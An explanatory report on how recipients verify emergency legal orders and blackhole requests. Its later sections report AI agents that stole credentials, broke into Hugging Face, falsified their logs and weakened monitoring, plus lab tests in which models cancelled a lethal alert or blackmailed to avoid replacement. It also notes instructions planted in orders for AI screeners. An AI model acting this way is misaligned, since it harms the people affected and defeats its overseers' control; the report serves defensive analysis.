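Many operators evidently did not apply the safeguards against false blackhole requests. *Weaponizing BGP Using Communities*, a set of researchers' slides from APRICOT 2019, lists the safeguards "in theory" and then describes how a network could use a blackhole request to get a carrier to discard traffic for someone else's address. The researchers found that this worked well, even from a distance, and was hard to spot. It worked partly because carriers, which normally ignore announcements for very small blocks of addresses, have to make an exception for blackhole requests, which usually concern a single address.

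Blackhole requests also travelled further than they should, since a carrier is supposed to keep them within its own network. *A Taxonomy of Attacks using BGP Blackholing* (Miller and Pelsser, 2019) cites measurements in which about 80 percent of blackhole labels crossed at most four networks. The rest went further, and some crossed eleven. These figures don't measure how many carriers failed to check who held the address.

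In June 2024 one of the largest carriers accepted a blackhole request for the address 1.1.1.1 from a network that had no right to make it. The American company Cloudflare uses that address to run a free service for looking up domain names. *Cloudflare 1.1.1.1 incident on June 27, 2024* (Herdes, Zhang and Ryan, 2024) reports that a Brazilian network, Eletronet, began announcing the address as its own at 18:51 UTC. A minute later the carrier took the announcement for a blackhole request and began discarding its customers' traffic to 1.1.1.1.

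Cloudflare raised the alarm internally at 20:03, more than an hour after the trouble started. The blocking appeared to be over by 22:16. The blocking and a routing error at another network had made the service unreachable from more than 300 networks in 70 countries, though they affected less than 1 percent of users in Britain and Germany.

It may well have been an accident. Engineers have long used 1.1.1.1 as a test address inside their own networks, and such settings sometimes leak out. But the carrier's routers would have treated a deliberate forgery the same way.

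Cloudflare had published a signed record naming itself as the only network entitled to announce that block of addresses. Herdes and colleagues explained that carriers often check blackhole requests against looser lists in public routing registries, which don't establish who has the power to block an address. The signed records don't fit blackholing well either. Cloudflare's record covered the block of 256 addresses but didn't allow announcements for single ones, so a genuine request from Cloudflare to block one address would also have failed the check. Signing a separate record for every address would take thousands of records and make it easier for an impostor to divert traffic from a single address.

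Engineers had proposed a new kind of signed record stating who may ask for traffic to a block of addresses to be discarded, but the proposal had expired by the time of the incident. In March 2026 an operator posting as ytti (2026) suggested a simpler fix on a network operators' mailing list. Carriers would use the existing signed records and, for blackhole requests only, read each one as covering every individual address in its block. Snijders called this a reasonable precaution. The check would have rejected Eletronet's request.

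Read strictly, though, the rule would also stop a small carrier from passing on its customers' genuine requests, because the records name the customers and not the carrier. The rule was also still only a suggestion. Each carrier chooses how it checks requests, so the protection of an address depends partly on companies its owner has never dealt with.

### Ordering a stop to someone else's system

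ACME requires the proof to come with the request, and the blackholing rules let a network block traffic only to addresses it holds. Both spare the recipient from judging a stranger's story, which compliance staff at Discord and Tucows had to do. A government ordering someone else's system to stop can't simply adopt either method.

A government issuing an emergency order usually doesn't own the system it wants to stop. If governments could stop only their own systems, they couldn't take down a fraudster's website. Emergency orders exist largely for cases where the owner is unwilling to act, can't be reached or is causing the danger. Because the government isn't the owner, it usually won't hold a key that the system already recognises.

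An operator could give a government such a key in advance, perhaps as a condition of its licence. The system could then obey the government's commands automatically, as a certificate server does under ACME. But a thief could also use the key to stop the system, and an official could use it without good cause. Shutting down a phone network this way would be a disaster, whereas a thief who uses a leaked key to revoke its certificate does only what the rules already require.

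A signature made with a leaked key proves that the key has leaked, but a digital signature on a government's order wouldn't prove that the emergency is real, so someone would still have to check the facts or trust the official.

A government's closest equivalent to ownership is jurisdiction, which is much harder for a machine to check. A router can compare an address with a signed record of who holds it, but no comparable record lists which court may switch off which website. Network engineers could not agree whether a Texas court should be able to take a Dutch site's .com domain offline. Narrower limits are easier to enforce. If an office's orders could affect only one tunnel, a carrier's equipment could apply that limit automatically, even if a forged order was convincing.

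Certificate issuers treat the police differently from a certificate's owner. An officer who wants to stop a criminal website can't sign a request with the site's key, so the issuer's staff have to investigate the complaint. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules, issuers should give a complaint from a law enforcement official more weight than one from a dissatisfied customer, but that passage doesn't include a way to confirm that the complaint came from the police.

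## Building verification into the order: EU electronic orders and the US signature bill

A government can make its orders easier to authenticate by sending them in a form that recipients can check. Since 18 August 2026, the European Union has had rules for doing this with demands for user data that cross its internal borders. In 2021, American senators proposed a narrower measure, digital signatures on certain court orders, but Congress never passed it.

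### The e-Evidence Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation, lets an authority in one EU country order a provider in another to preserve or hand over data. Previously, the authority generally had to go through officials in the other country or rely on the provider's goodwill. The regulation covers messaging services, cloud hosts, online marketplaces, and domain registrars and registries, wherever they store the data. It doesn't cover financial services, including banks such as Revolut, or the seizure of domains.

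Who may issue an order depends on how sensitive the data is. A judge, a court or a public prosecutor can order subscriber data, such as a customer's name and phone number, or the internet addresses needed to identify a user. Only a judge or court can order the content of messages or traffic data, which includes a phone's location. Police can draft orders, but a judge must approve them first, or a prosecutor can if the data is of the less sensitive kind. The regulation calls this approval "validation."

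In an emergency, police can issue an order for subscriber or identifying data without prior validation if they can't get validation in time and their national law allows this in a similar domestic case. They must then seek validation within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. The exception doesn't cover location data, so a European officer using this procedure needs a judge's approval to get a missing person's location, even at night. An American officer can ask a carrier for the location on her own statement alone.

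The provider has ten days to send the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An emergency is an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety, or to infrastructure that people's safety depends on. Unlike an American emergency data request (EDR), the order is binding, and national authorities must be able to fine a provider up to 2 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for not complying.

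Before a provider can be fined for missing a deadline, the issuing authority has to ask an authority in the provider's country to enforce the order. The provider can object, for example by arguing that no competent authority issued the order, and has to pay only if it still disobeys after the authority in its country has confirmed it. A forger can therefore threaten a fine but can't get one imposed without showing the forgery to a real official.

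It is less clear what happens to a provider that obeys a forgery. The regulation protects providers from liability for harm that results solely from obeying an order in good faith, but data protection duties still apply. The article that grants this protection doesn't mention forged orders.

Every provider covered by the rules must also name an addressee in the EU to receive orders. This is one of the provider's own establishments or, if it has none in the EU, a legal representative. Judge-Raza (2026) warns in *EU e-Evidence*, a briefing for American companies, that the addressee needs the authority and resources to act on orders, not just receive them.

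A single addressee helps against forgery because an order that arrives anywhere else is unusual. In an emergency, however, if the addressee misses the deadline, the authority may send the order to any of the provider's other establishments in the EU. A branch office that gets such an order can ask the addressee whether the first one arrived.

### An emergency order from Germany to Ireland

Suppose someone uses a messaging account to threaten a shooting at a German school. A German prosecutor wants the account holder's name and address, and the provider's addressee is in Ireland.

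The order is supposed to travel through what the regulation calls the decentralised IT system, a set of national systems joined by gateways called access points, which use a common European technology called e-CODEX. Countries may build their own national system or use JUDEX, which the European Commission developed. So far they have all chosen JUDEX, according to Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching*, an article by a Bird & Bird lawyer.

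The European Commission's *User Manual for the Reference Implementation Software Competent Authorities Module* (2026) shows that a prosecutor first logs in and selects her authority. The login proves only that someone has the credentials of a user registered with that authority. She then fills in a standard form with the account, the data she wants, the criminal law that applies and the reasons for the emergency. The provider sees those reasons but doesn't receive the summary of the case or her grounds for thinking the order necessary and proportionate, so its staff have little information to check the reasons against.

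Next she signs the form with a qualified electronic signature, or her office applies a qualified electronic seal, which identifies an organisation instead of a person. "Qualified" means a supervised company has checked the holder's identity and the secret key is stored in certified hardware. A valid signature or seal shows that the text was signed with that key, but not that the signer has the power to order this data.

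Each country must tell the Commission which of its authorities may issue or validate orders, and the European Judicial Network, which connects prosecutors and judges across the EU, publishes the names on its website. The IT system has its own database of authorities and the areas they cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025), which sets the system's technical rules, gives authorities, but not providers, access to that database, so a provider's staff would have to use the public list to check whether an authority may issue or validate an order.

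The German access point then sends the order to the Irish one. The technical rules provide for connected systems to check each other's digital certificates, much as a browser checks a website's. They also require proof that a message came from its stated source and that nobody altered it on the way. These checks prove to the Irish system that the order left the German system, but not that a prosecutor wrote it.

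The provider picks up the order through a website or an automatic connection to the Irish system. This connection proves that the provider is dealing with the Irish system, but the provider has no direct link to the prosecutor. It has to trust the two governments' systems to deliver the order and rely on the signature to show who wrote it.

The eight-hour deadline starts when the order arrives. The provider must quickly preserve the data, which does little harm even if the order is false. It can then use the remaining time to check the order. As under the terrorist content rules, the deadline pauses while the provider seeks clarification of a faulty order.

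Sending the reply through the system is itself a check. If a forger emailed a copy of a genuine order, a provider that replies only through the system would send the data to a registered authority instead of the forger. The authority can also supply a public key for encrypting the data. A thief who had only the prosecutor's password would then receive a file he couldn't read, as long as the matching private key was stored elsewhere and the provider accepted only keys certified by the German state.

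### When the official account is stolen

The access points don't protect against a thief who can log in as the prosecutor. They would deliver his forged order from Germany to Ireland and make it look more trustworthy than any email.

The signature is the main obstacle left for a thief who has stolen an official's password. In the European Commission's *User Manual for the Reference Implementation Software Service Providers Web-based Interface* (2026), a provider signs its reply form by downloading it, entering a PIN and uploading the signed copy. If authorities sign their orders in a similar way, with a key on a card, the thief also needs the card and the PIN. But if an office's server applies the office's seal to anything a logged-in user submits, anyone who can log in can get a forged order sealed.

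JUDEX also has a "one-to-many" function for emergencies that lets an authority upload a signed document and send the request to many recipients. This could save police hours when they don't know which service a kidnapper uses, but a thief who got a false document through could also reach many providers at once.

A corrupt official, or an honest one deceived by a hoaxer, can pass every technical check. Validation by a judge or prosecutor is the safeguard, but in a police emergency it may come 40 hours after the provider's deadline. According to a note on the order form, the provider will not be told about the validation. It will see a withdrawal if the authority has to withdraw the order, but otherwise it can't tell whether anyone ever approved it.

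When an order asks for traffic or content data, an authority in the provider's country usually gets a copy. In an emergency it has 96 hours to object. By then the provider has normally sent the data, and an instruction to delete it only works if the recipient is a real prosecutor, because someone who forged the order would ignore it.

If someone steals an account, investigators should be able to use the system's records to find every provider that got an order from it, because the technical rules require the system to log security events and prove who sent and received each message. A thief who hijacks a mailbox, by contrast, can delete the sent messages.

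### An unfinished rollout

The regulation depends on national laws that many countries had not adopted when it took effect on 18 August 2026. A companion directive had set a deadline of 18 February for adopting them. About a week before the regulation took effect, Conventus Law reported that 11 of the 27 member states had adopted laws, six had published drafts and ten had published nothing. The 11 included Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, and Germany, whose law came into force on 18 August, according to the German Federal Government's *Transmitting digital evidence more quickly*. They also included Denmark, which is bound by the directive but does not take part in the regulation.

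Providers had little time to register their addressees. Bird & Bird reported in February that the Commission's registration tool was not yet available. The tool appeared only in April, and most providers had to register by 18 August. A provider gets its login to JUDEX only after registering. Neither the Commission nor the national authorities seem to have published a count of registered providers.

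Six weeks before the start, EuroISPA, an association of internet providers, called for a grace period in *e-Evidence Regulation* (2026). It estimated that the industry needed at least 18 months to build compliant systems once the technical specifications were final, and complained that they weren't final anywhere. Its members would pay for the work, so they had an interest in delay. But Conventus Law also advised providers not to assume that the system would be available.

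The duty to use the IT system took effect on 28 July 2026, one year after the Commission adopted the technical rules and three weeks before the regulation itself applied, so the law left no transition period. If the system isn't working, authorities may send orders by "the most appropriate alternative means". The regulation doesn't specify these means, but they must be swift, secure and reliable and must allow the recipient to establish authenticity. The eight-hour deadline still applies. Judge-Raza told American companies to expect temporary channels and workarounds.

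An order sent outside the system must carry an official stamp, an electronic seal or an equivalent in addition to the signature. The seal offers much stronger protection than the stamp, because a forger can copy a stamp but not an electronic seal.

In late July, the Commission's staff published informal advice on the countries that weren't ready. They considered it risky for an authority to issue orders before its country had notified the Commission that the authority was competent. Providers can therefore do a simple check by looking for the authority named in an order on the published list. If it isn't there, the order may be an honest mistake or a forgery, and the provider has good reason to query it in either case.

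From 2028, the Commission will publish the first official statistics on these orders. The yearly figures will cover how many orders authorities issued, how many of those providers fulfilled, and how often a judge or prosecutor refused to validate an order after it was issued. The regulation doesn't require a count of forged orders, so the statistics won't show how often forgers succeed.

### Why two channels help a forger

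A forger who can't get into the IT system can still send an order by email. Until the system is complete, genuine orders may also arrive by email, so a provider can't reject an order just because it was emailed.

As an invented example, suppose a provider receives 1,000 orders a year, all by email, and ten of them (1 percent) are forged. If nine-tenths of the 990 genuine orders move to the secure system and the forgers stay with email, 109 emailed orders remain, about 9 percent of them forged. If all the genuine orders move, every emailed order is a forgery and the provider can reject them all. The secure system therefore protects a provider best once it stops accepting orders by email. Until then, the provider should at least check emailed orders much more strictly, and it will have fewer to check.

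During the transition, a forger can also claim that JUDEX is down or that the sender's office isn't connected yet. Staff who have never used the system may believe either claim, because both are often true.

Some of this will outlast the transition. The technical rules set a target of at least 98 percent availability, excluding scheduled maintenance, so a national system could be down for about seven days a year and still meet it. The system also doesn't carry evidence files larger than 25 megabytes, so an authority that sends its order through JUDEX may still have to receive the data another way. A provider should agree on that route through the system rather than in a later email.

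Espina Ramos, a Spanish prosecutor, has pointed out that authorities can also choose other procedures, including some with no basis in EU law. This flexibility helps an investigator who needs several kinds of evidence from one country, but providers will keep getting genuine requests that never pass through the system.

The rules offer some ways to check an order that arrives outside the system. If a country's part of the system fails, the country must promptly say so on a website or tell its providers, so a provider can check whether a claimed outage is real. The authority that sends the order must also record it in its national system without undue delay. A provider can call the authority, using contact details it has found independently, and ask for that record. Neither check helps much if the authority never connected to the system, and the provider then has to rely on an ordinary callback.

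### One hour for terrorist content

The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives a host one hour to remove material, compared with eight hours to produce evidence in an emergency. An authority must send the removal order electronically to the host's contact point, in a way that leaves a written record and lets the host authenticate the sender. The host must also be able to establish exactly when the order was sent and received, because the hour runs from receipt. Secure email, a platform or a registered electronic delivery service could all qualify.

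An authority must normally give a host 12 hours' notice before its first order. The host can also use that time to look up the authority in the Commission's online register, call it and save the number, which would take too long once the hour has started. A forger could send a false notice first, so the notice is useful only if the host checks it.

Europol, the EU's police agency, runs an optional platform called PERCI through which authorities can send removal orders to hosts. It has the same strength and weakness as the National Coordinating Center (NCC) in American network shutdowns. Hosts have only one sender to recognise, but someone who stole an authority's account could send orders that appear to have passed a check.

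A one-hour deadline is easier to defend for removing material than it would be for disclosing data. The host must keep the removed material for six months and can restore it if the order turns out to be false. An authority in the host's own country can review an order from abroad within 72 hours. A forged order could still hide a news report the day before an election, and restoring it three days later would be of little use.

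### The Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act

In July 2021 a bipartisan group of US senators, including Ron Wyden, introduced the Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act. KrebsOnSecurity reported in 2022 that the bill would require federal, state and tribal courts to digitally sign orders that authorise surveillance, seize domains or remove online content. The signatures would have to meet standards developed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the bill called for funding to help state and tribal courts adopt the technology. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

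The US bill proposed digital signatures for orders but no delivery network like the European one. Courts could have kept sending orders by email, because a digital signature protects a document however it is sent.

Digital signatures would have worked well against the pasted copies of judges' signatures that the senators complained about, as long as the cryptography held. A signature requirement might also have exposed the fraudulent order that froze Kodex's domain, if that order claimed to come from an American court. The requirement wouldn't have covered the forged Cologne order that deceived Tucows, because Congress can't set signing rules for German courts.

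Most of the known forgeries were not court orders. The emergency data requests (EDRs) that fooled Discord, Apple and Meta did not need a judge's signature. The false letter to Verisign relied on a real ruling, and the thief who took cow.fi used false identity papers. The bill would have blocked forged court orders but left criminals free to use the other methods, including EDRs, which were already popular in 2021.

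To stop forged EDRs as well, police would have to sign their requests. A forger with a stolen mailbox would then also need an officer's key. This might have stopped the forger who deceived Discord, unless the key was stored on the same computer as the mailbox.

Signing orders would also have created the European problem of two channels. In the first years, some courts would have signed their orders and others wouldn't have, so a forger could have claimed to write from a court that hadn't started. A public list of the date each court started signing would solve much of this, because a registrar could treat any unsigned order from that court as suspect from then on.

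The signed text would also have to name the recipient and give an expiry date, to stop a thief from sending an old order to a different company.

### Costs for small courts and police forces

The usual objection to compulsory signatures is that small offices can't manage them. Each judge or officer needs a key, and someone has to check the person's identity before issuing it and cancel it when the person retires or loses the card that holds it. A rural court with a part-time judge may have no technical staff to do this. A judge who has left her card at the office can't sign an urgent warrant at three in the morning, and a company that refuses the unsigned version may delay the search for a kidnapped child.

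The keys themselves needn't cost much. If five officers in each of America's roughly 18,000 police organisations needed one, and each key cost a hypothetical $100 a year, the total would be $9 million a year. Most of the expense would probably come from training, replacing lost cards and answering calls at night.

Small offices could share that work. The European Commission supplies JUDEX to member states free of charge, and providers can use its web interface instead of building their own connection. An American state could run one signing service for all its county courts, with one help desk that stays open all night. However, a thief who got into the service could sign for every court in the state. To reduce this risk, the service could require a second person to approve each signature.

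A signature rule also needs an exception for judges who don't have their signing cards with them. A company could accept an unsigned warrant after calling the court on a number it already had. If most orders were signed, staff would have few such calls to make and could spend longer on each.

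## What a capable AI adds to forgery

A company that receives an unsigned warrant can call the court that supposedly issued it. A forger could now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write a convincing warrant and to imitate a voice on the call.

Most of the evidence concerns criminals who use AI as a tool but still choose the victim, collect the money and risk prison themselves. An AI system could in principle also forge an order on its own initiative, for example to keep someone from switching it off. Fear of arrest would not deter it, and many copies could try at once. Evidence about this possibility comes from laboratory tests and from a break-in by AI agents in July 2026.

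A forger has to find the right recipient, gain a credible identity, produce a convincing order, pass a callback check and choose a good moment. AI helps with some of these tasks much more than others.

### Finding a recipient and gaining an identity

AI does little to help a forger find the recipient, because SEARCH's list of companies' legal-response teams is already public. Getting an official identity to send the order from is harder. Forgers with compromised police mailboxes mostly got them by phishing or by buying stolen passwords, and AI is good at phishing.

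In 2024 Heiding and colleagues used AI to automate phishing, from researching each target to contacting them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that 54 percent of the targets clicked the link. Human experts did about as well, while traditional phishing got 12 percent to click. The AI could do the experts' work for thousands of targets at little extra cost.

Personal details make phishing messages more convincing, but by less than one might expect. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 ratings of AI-written phishing messages, and participants said they would open the link in 36.9 percent of them. On a scale of 0 to 100, the most personalised messages scored 7.6 points higher for convincingness than the least personalised ones. Participants only stated their intentions, so the click rate in a real inbox could be quite different.

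In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. They tried to get into the recipients' accounts, for instance by sending a malicious link under the pretext of moving to another messaging service. The FBI said they could then use an official's hijacked account to approach other officials.

In mid-June 2025, an impostor used an artificial voice to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress on the messaging app Signal and left two voicemails, according to a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today (*Rubio impersonator used AI in calls to foreign ministers*, 2025). The State Department thought the aim was to get information or access to accounts. One official said the attempts had failed and were "not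 very sophisticated" (Lee, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, 2025).

Lee also described earlier calls in a voice that sounded like Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The caller seemed to have obtained the contacts from Wiles's personal phone, and may have needed them as much as the voice. The calls didn't come from her number, so anyone who called her back on that number could have exposed the impostor.

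The impersonations continued, and the FBI's December notice, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), traced them back to 2023. The impostors asked for money transfers, copies of passports, introductions to other people, and codes that would give them the target's contact list. The notice doesn't mention emergency orders, but a stolen official account would help someone forge them.

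AI agents have also chosen for themselves which identity to use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. An agent seeking access to a restricted dataset chose one stolen credential over another because the account looked more established, which made approval more likely. A portal that scores requesters by their history, as Kodex does, would face the same tactic.

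The agents had less success with enrolment. Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, and OpenAI saw no agent succeed in creating a new account. Strong enrolment checks and phishing-resistant logins would therefore remain useful against AI.

### Writing the order

AI can imitate official language well enough that style is now poor evidence of authenticity. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared phishing emails from an industry archive with emails that a language model wrote using people's social media data. Participants rated the AI emails 4.17 for realism on average and the archived ones 3.77. They were less suspicious of AI emails that seemed more personal or came from a more credible sender.

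The participants judged ordinary emails, so the study can't show how often a compliance clerk would accept an AI-written court order. Clerks see many more legal documents than most people do, but they have less time for each.

The forged Cologne order fooled a German speaker at Tucows, so AI couldn't have improved it much. But AI could let someone with no German and no legal training produce a similar document, and then others for courts in a dozen countries. The FBI advises looking for laws that don't fit the supposed sender, but this catches only careless forgers, and AI makes such mistakes easy to avoid.

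AI can't add a false case to a court's register without breaking into the register. If a reviewer asks the court to look up the case number, how well the order is written doesn't affect the result.

### Surviving the callback

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can hear that a caller is artificial. Its 22 listeners heard scripted openings of four scam calls, each 10 to 15 seconds long, delivered by both human speakers and AI voices in a calm and an urgent tone. They identified the voice correctly 37.5 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Most listeners thought the voice was human in six of the eight AI clips, and most thought it was AI in five of the eight human clips.

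The study had so few listeners, and only two AI and two human voices, that a different set of voices could have produced a different score. The listeners' reasons are more informative, because they relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also contained. The FBI tells people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, although it concedes that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Bhatti and colleagues' results suggest that listening closely offers little protection.

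*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) reports that listeners in a study by Barrington and colleagues mistook a cloned voice for the real person about 80 percent of the time. They recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60 percent of the time.

Voice cloning matters most where the two sides know each other. A clerk at Discord has never heard most police officers speak, so a forger can use any confident voice. Under SOP 303, the American procedure for shutting down mobile networks, a few dozen officials may request a shutdown. Staff at the National Coordinating Center (NCC) may recognise some of their voices, but cloning removes that protection.

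A cloned voice helps a forger who makes the call or has supplied the callback number. Even a perfect clone doesn't redirect a call that the company makes to a number from its own files. But the forger could phone the agency's duty desk first, posing as a superior, and tell the desk to confirm the request when the company calls. To guard against this, the company can ask the officer who answers to find the case in the agency's records.

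AI can also hold a conversation. Bhatti and colleagues cite ViKing, a system that combines a language model with a synthetic voice and a phone connection. In controlled experiments, it got people to reveal sensitive information. A forger could use a similar system to answer callbacks at any hour and in many languages, which would otherwise take accomplices.

The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (September 2026) warned that scammers can also use AI to appear as officials on video calls. Some still wear fake police uniforms and build mock government offices. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about such impostors between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, but it doesn't estimate how many of the impostors used AI. The victims were also members of the public, not companies handling legal orders.

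Losses were larger when the supposed official was foreign, averaging about $77,000 per complaint in schemes aimed at foreign nationals, students and ethnic communities, compared with about $26,000 overall. The FBI noted that threats from unknown officials overseas are hard to verify, which may explain part of the difference. Companies have the same difficulty with foreign police.

### Choosing the moment

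A forged order is more believable just after a real event, such as the court ruling that preceded the false letter to Verisign. Software that reads new rulings could draft such a letter within minutes, before the winning side's lawyers had sent a real one. It could also send a forged police order at an hour when a small force has nobody at the desk.

Early on 11 July, one of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in found a way to make the company's servers release private files. Other agents acted on the news, and within hours the share taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent.

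The agents were much worse at prediction. Their software environments sometimes reset without warning, and some claimed to have found a pattern. One persuaded others to hurry their plans before a wave of resets that didn't come. An AI forger might therefore exploit a public event quickly but misjudge something it can't observe, such as when a particular clerk goes off duty.

### Several callbacks and many agents

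A cautious recipient can call more than one party, such as the police force, the prosecutor and the court. A forger then has to deceive or control all of them and keep their stories consistent. People find it hard to keep the stories consistent, but AI agents can share a full record of what each agent has told everyone.

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and roughly 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score their tests. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments for much of that time.

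Agents organised like this could divide the work of a forgery. One could send the order, another could answer the supervisor's telephone and a third could pose as the prosecutor's office, all working from the same notes. If the forger supplied all three contacts, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the word of one.

The number of confirmations matters less than whether they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forger has a 10 percent chance of getting a false confirmation from each of three contacts. If the chances are independent, all three confirm the order 0.1 percent of the time. But if a single trick, such as taking over a shared telephone system, produces all three confirmations in 5 percent of cases, the overall chance rises to about 5.1 percent. A recipient therefore gains more from one contact at a separate organisation than from two more people in the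 same office.

Working at scale also lets a forger make more attempts. A forger whose requests succeed only 1 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of at least one success in 300 tries. But the failed requests leave traces, which companies that share a portal can compare.

Many agents calling at once could also tie up a small police force's telephone line, so that nobody answers the callback. The recipient should then wait or limit what it releases, and not take silence as confirmation. The agents sometimes took silence as agreement. Their rules let others veto a proposal, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a high-stakes plan before going ahead.

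The agents often coordinated poorly in other ways. Some ignored instructions to hold off, and one admitted it had accidentally impersonated another. Anyone could post under any name, so some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but nobody had checked that claim. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

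The agents also spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI wasn't using. METR's account has limits too, because the investigators had to rely on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and that AI made mistakes. The break-in is good evidence that agents can organise themselves on a large scale without permission, but much weaker evidence that they could keep up a consistent deception by phone.

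### An AI acting on its own

A false message that an emergency is over can be as dangerous as a false order to stop something. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI models would send one. *Agentic misalignment* describes a fictional company where an executive plans to replace the AI that oversees its email. He becomes trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert goes to the emergency services. The AI can cancel the alert, a power meant for drills and false alarms, but is instructed to do so only if it is certain that the alarm is false.

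Anthropic told ten models to pursue a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans, then ran the scenario 100 times with each. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled the alert in 94 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 65 percent, GPT-4.5 in 7 percent and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Anthropic left out models that cancelled the alert more than 1 percent of the time when they had no reason to let the executive die, because those models might have misunderstood the situation.

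The company had given the AI the power to cancel alerts, so it didn't have to forge anyone's identity, and a digital signature on the cancellation would have been valid. Only the claim behind the cancellation was false, so the dispatcher could have discovered the problem by calling someone in the building or requiring a second person to confirm that the alarm was false.

Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived" and said that nobody should set up an AI this way. The prompts suggested that the executive's death was the only way to achieve the model's goal. A model might have cancelled the alert because it recognised the scenario as fiction. In a related test, though, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5 percent of those where its output described the situation as a test. Anthropic cautioned that such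 statements may not reflect how a model reaches its decisions.

All ten models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Newer models weren't always better than older ones. Claude Sonnet 3.6 cancelled the alert in 93 percent of runs, its successor 3.7 never did, and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 22 percent.

The Hugging Face incident shows some newer models in a real setting. One agent found that it could send email from a hijacked system and considered writing to the owner of a restricted dataset. It asked the other agents to consent or object. Another agent objected that the email would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agents thus refused to deceive a person even while they were hacking a company's servers. This is a single case, and METR found that ethical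 objections rarely changed what the agents did.

The closest thing to a forged official message came from one of Anthropic's simulations, in which Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed an executive's wife about his affair. It signed the email "Security System" and presented it as an automatic alert required by company policy, but no such policy existed.

Neither Anthropic's experiments nor METR's investigation includes a case of an AI forging a court, police or government order on its own initiative. The FBI's warnings all concern people who use AI. But the agents in July 2026 stole credentials and disguised malicious files as routine tests, so AI agents have already shown the skills involved.

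### When an AI reads the order

A company that gets hundreds of requests a day may let an AI model read them first. The model could compare every sender's domain with a list of real agencies and detect when a sender cites a kidnapping but asks for bank statements. Its checks would be as thorough at night as during the day, and staff could have more time for callbacks.

A capable AI could also be fooled by a forged message. In another of Anthropic's scenarios, models received an email that claimed to come from a rival company and asked for confidential defence blueprints. All 16 models sent the documents in some of the runs where the rival supposedly shared their goals and their employer didn't, even though they had no specific evidence that the email was genuine. Anthropic recorded only one leak when there was no such conflict, so most of the leaks depended on the models having a motive to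 comply. Anthropic concluded that models, like people, can fall for scams.

METR saw a similar weakness when it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts. The reviewing model often adopted the agent's point of view. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code and labelled it a harmless diagnostic, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI reviewer partly excused the submission because other agents had approved it and, as far as the agent knew, the owner might have too. A model that reasons this way about an emergency data request (EDR) might accept the words "approved by my supervisor" as approval.

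OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring. An emergency order is full of instructions, and a forger can add some meant for the AI model screening it rather than for the clerk. The model should therefore treat the order as evidence to examine, and it shouldn't have the power to release data or freeze a domain.

A company also needs a record of its checks that the AI can't alter. Agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to make their own logs show one command while they ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small tests. If an AI makes the callbacks, proof of each call should come from the telephone system.

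Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes, unlike human reviewers at different companies. If many companies use the same model to check orders, a forger who finds wording that gets past it could use that wording at all of them.

### What the December 2026 discoveries mean for signatures

A digital signature depends on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. For RSA keys, the problem is finding the two primes that multiply to give a large number. Anyone who could solve it could calculate a prosecutor's secret key from her public key and sign any order in her name. The recipient's software would accept the signature, even though the prosecutor still had her card and PIN.

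On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each company, during tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves, because they come from the mathematics. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They had informed the US government and were keeping their methods secret.

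They named no algorithms and did not mention signatures, so it isn't public whether the weaknesses would let anyone forge a signature. The worry is reasonable because encryption and signatures often rely on related mathematics. If the weaknesses affected a widely used signature method, attackers could forge the signed orders that American senators proposed in 2021 and Europe introduced in 2026, wherever those orders relied on that method.

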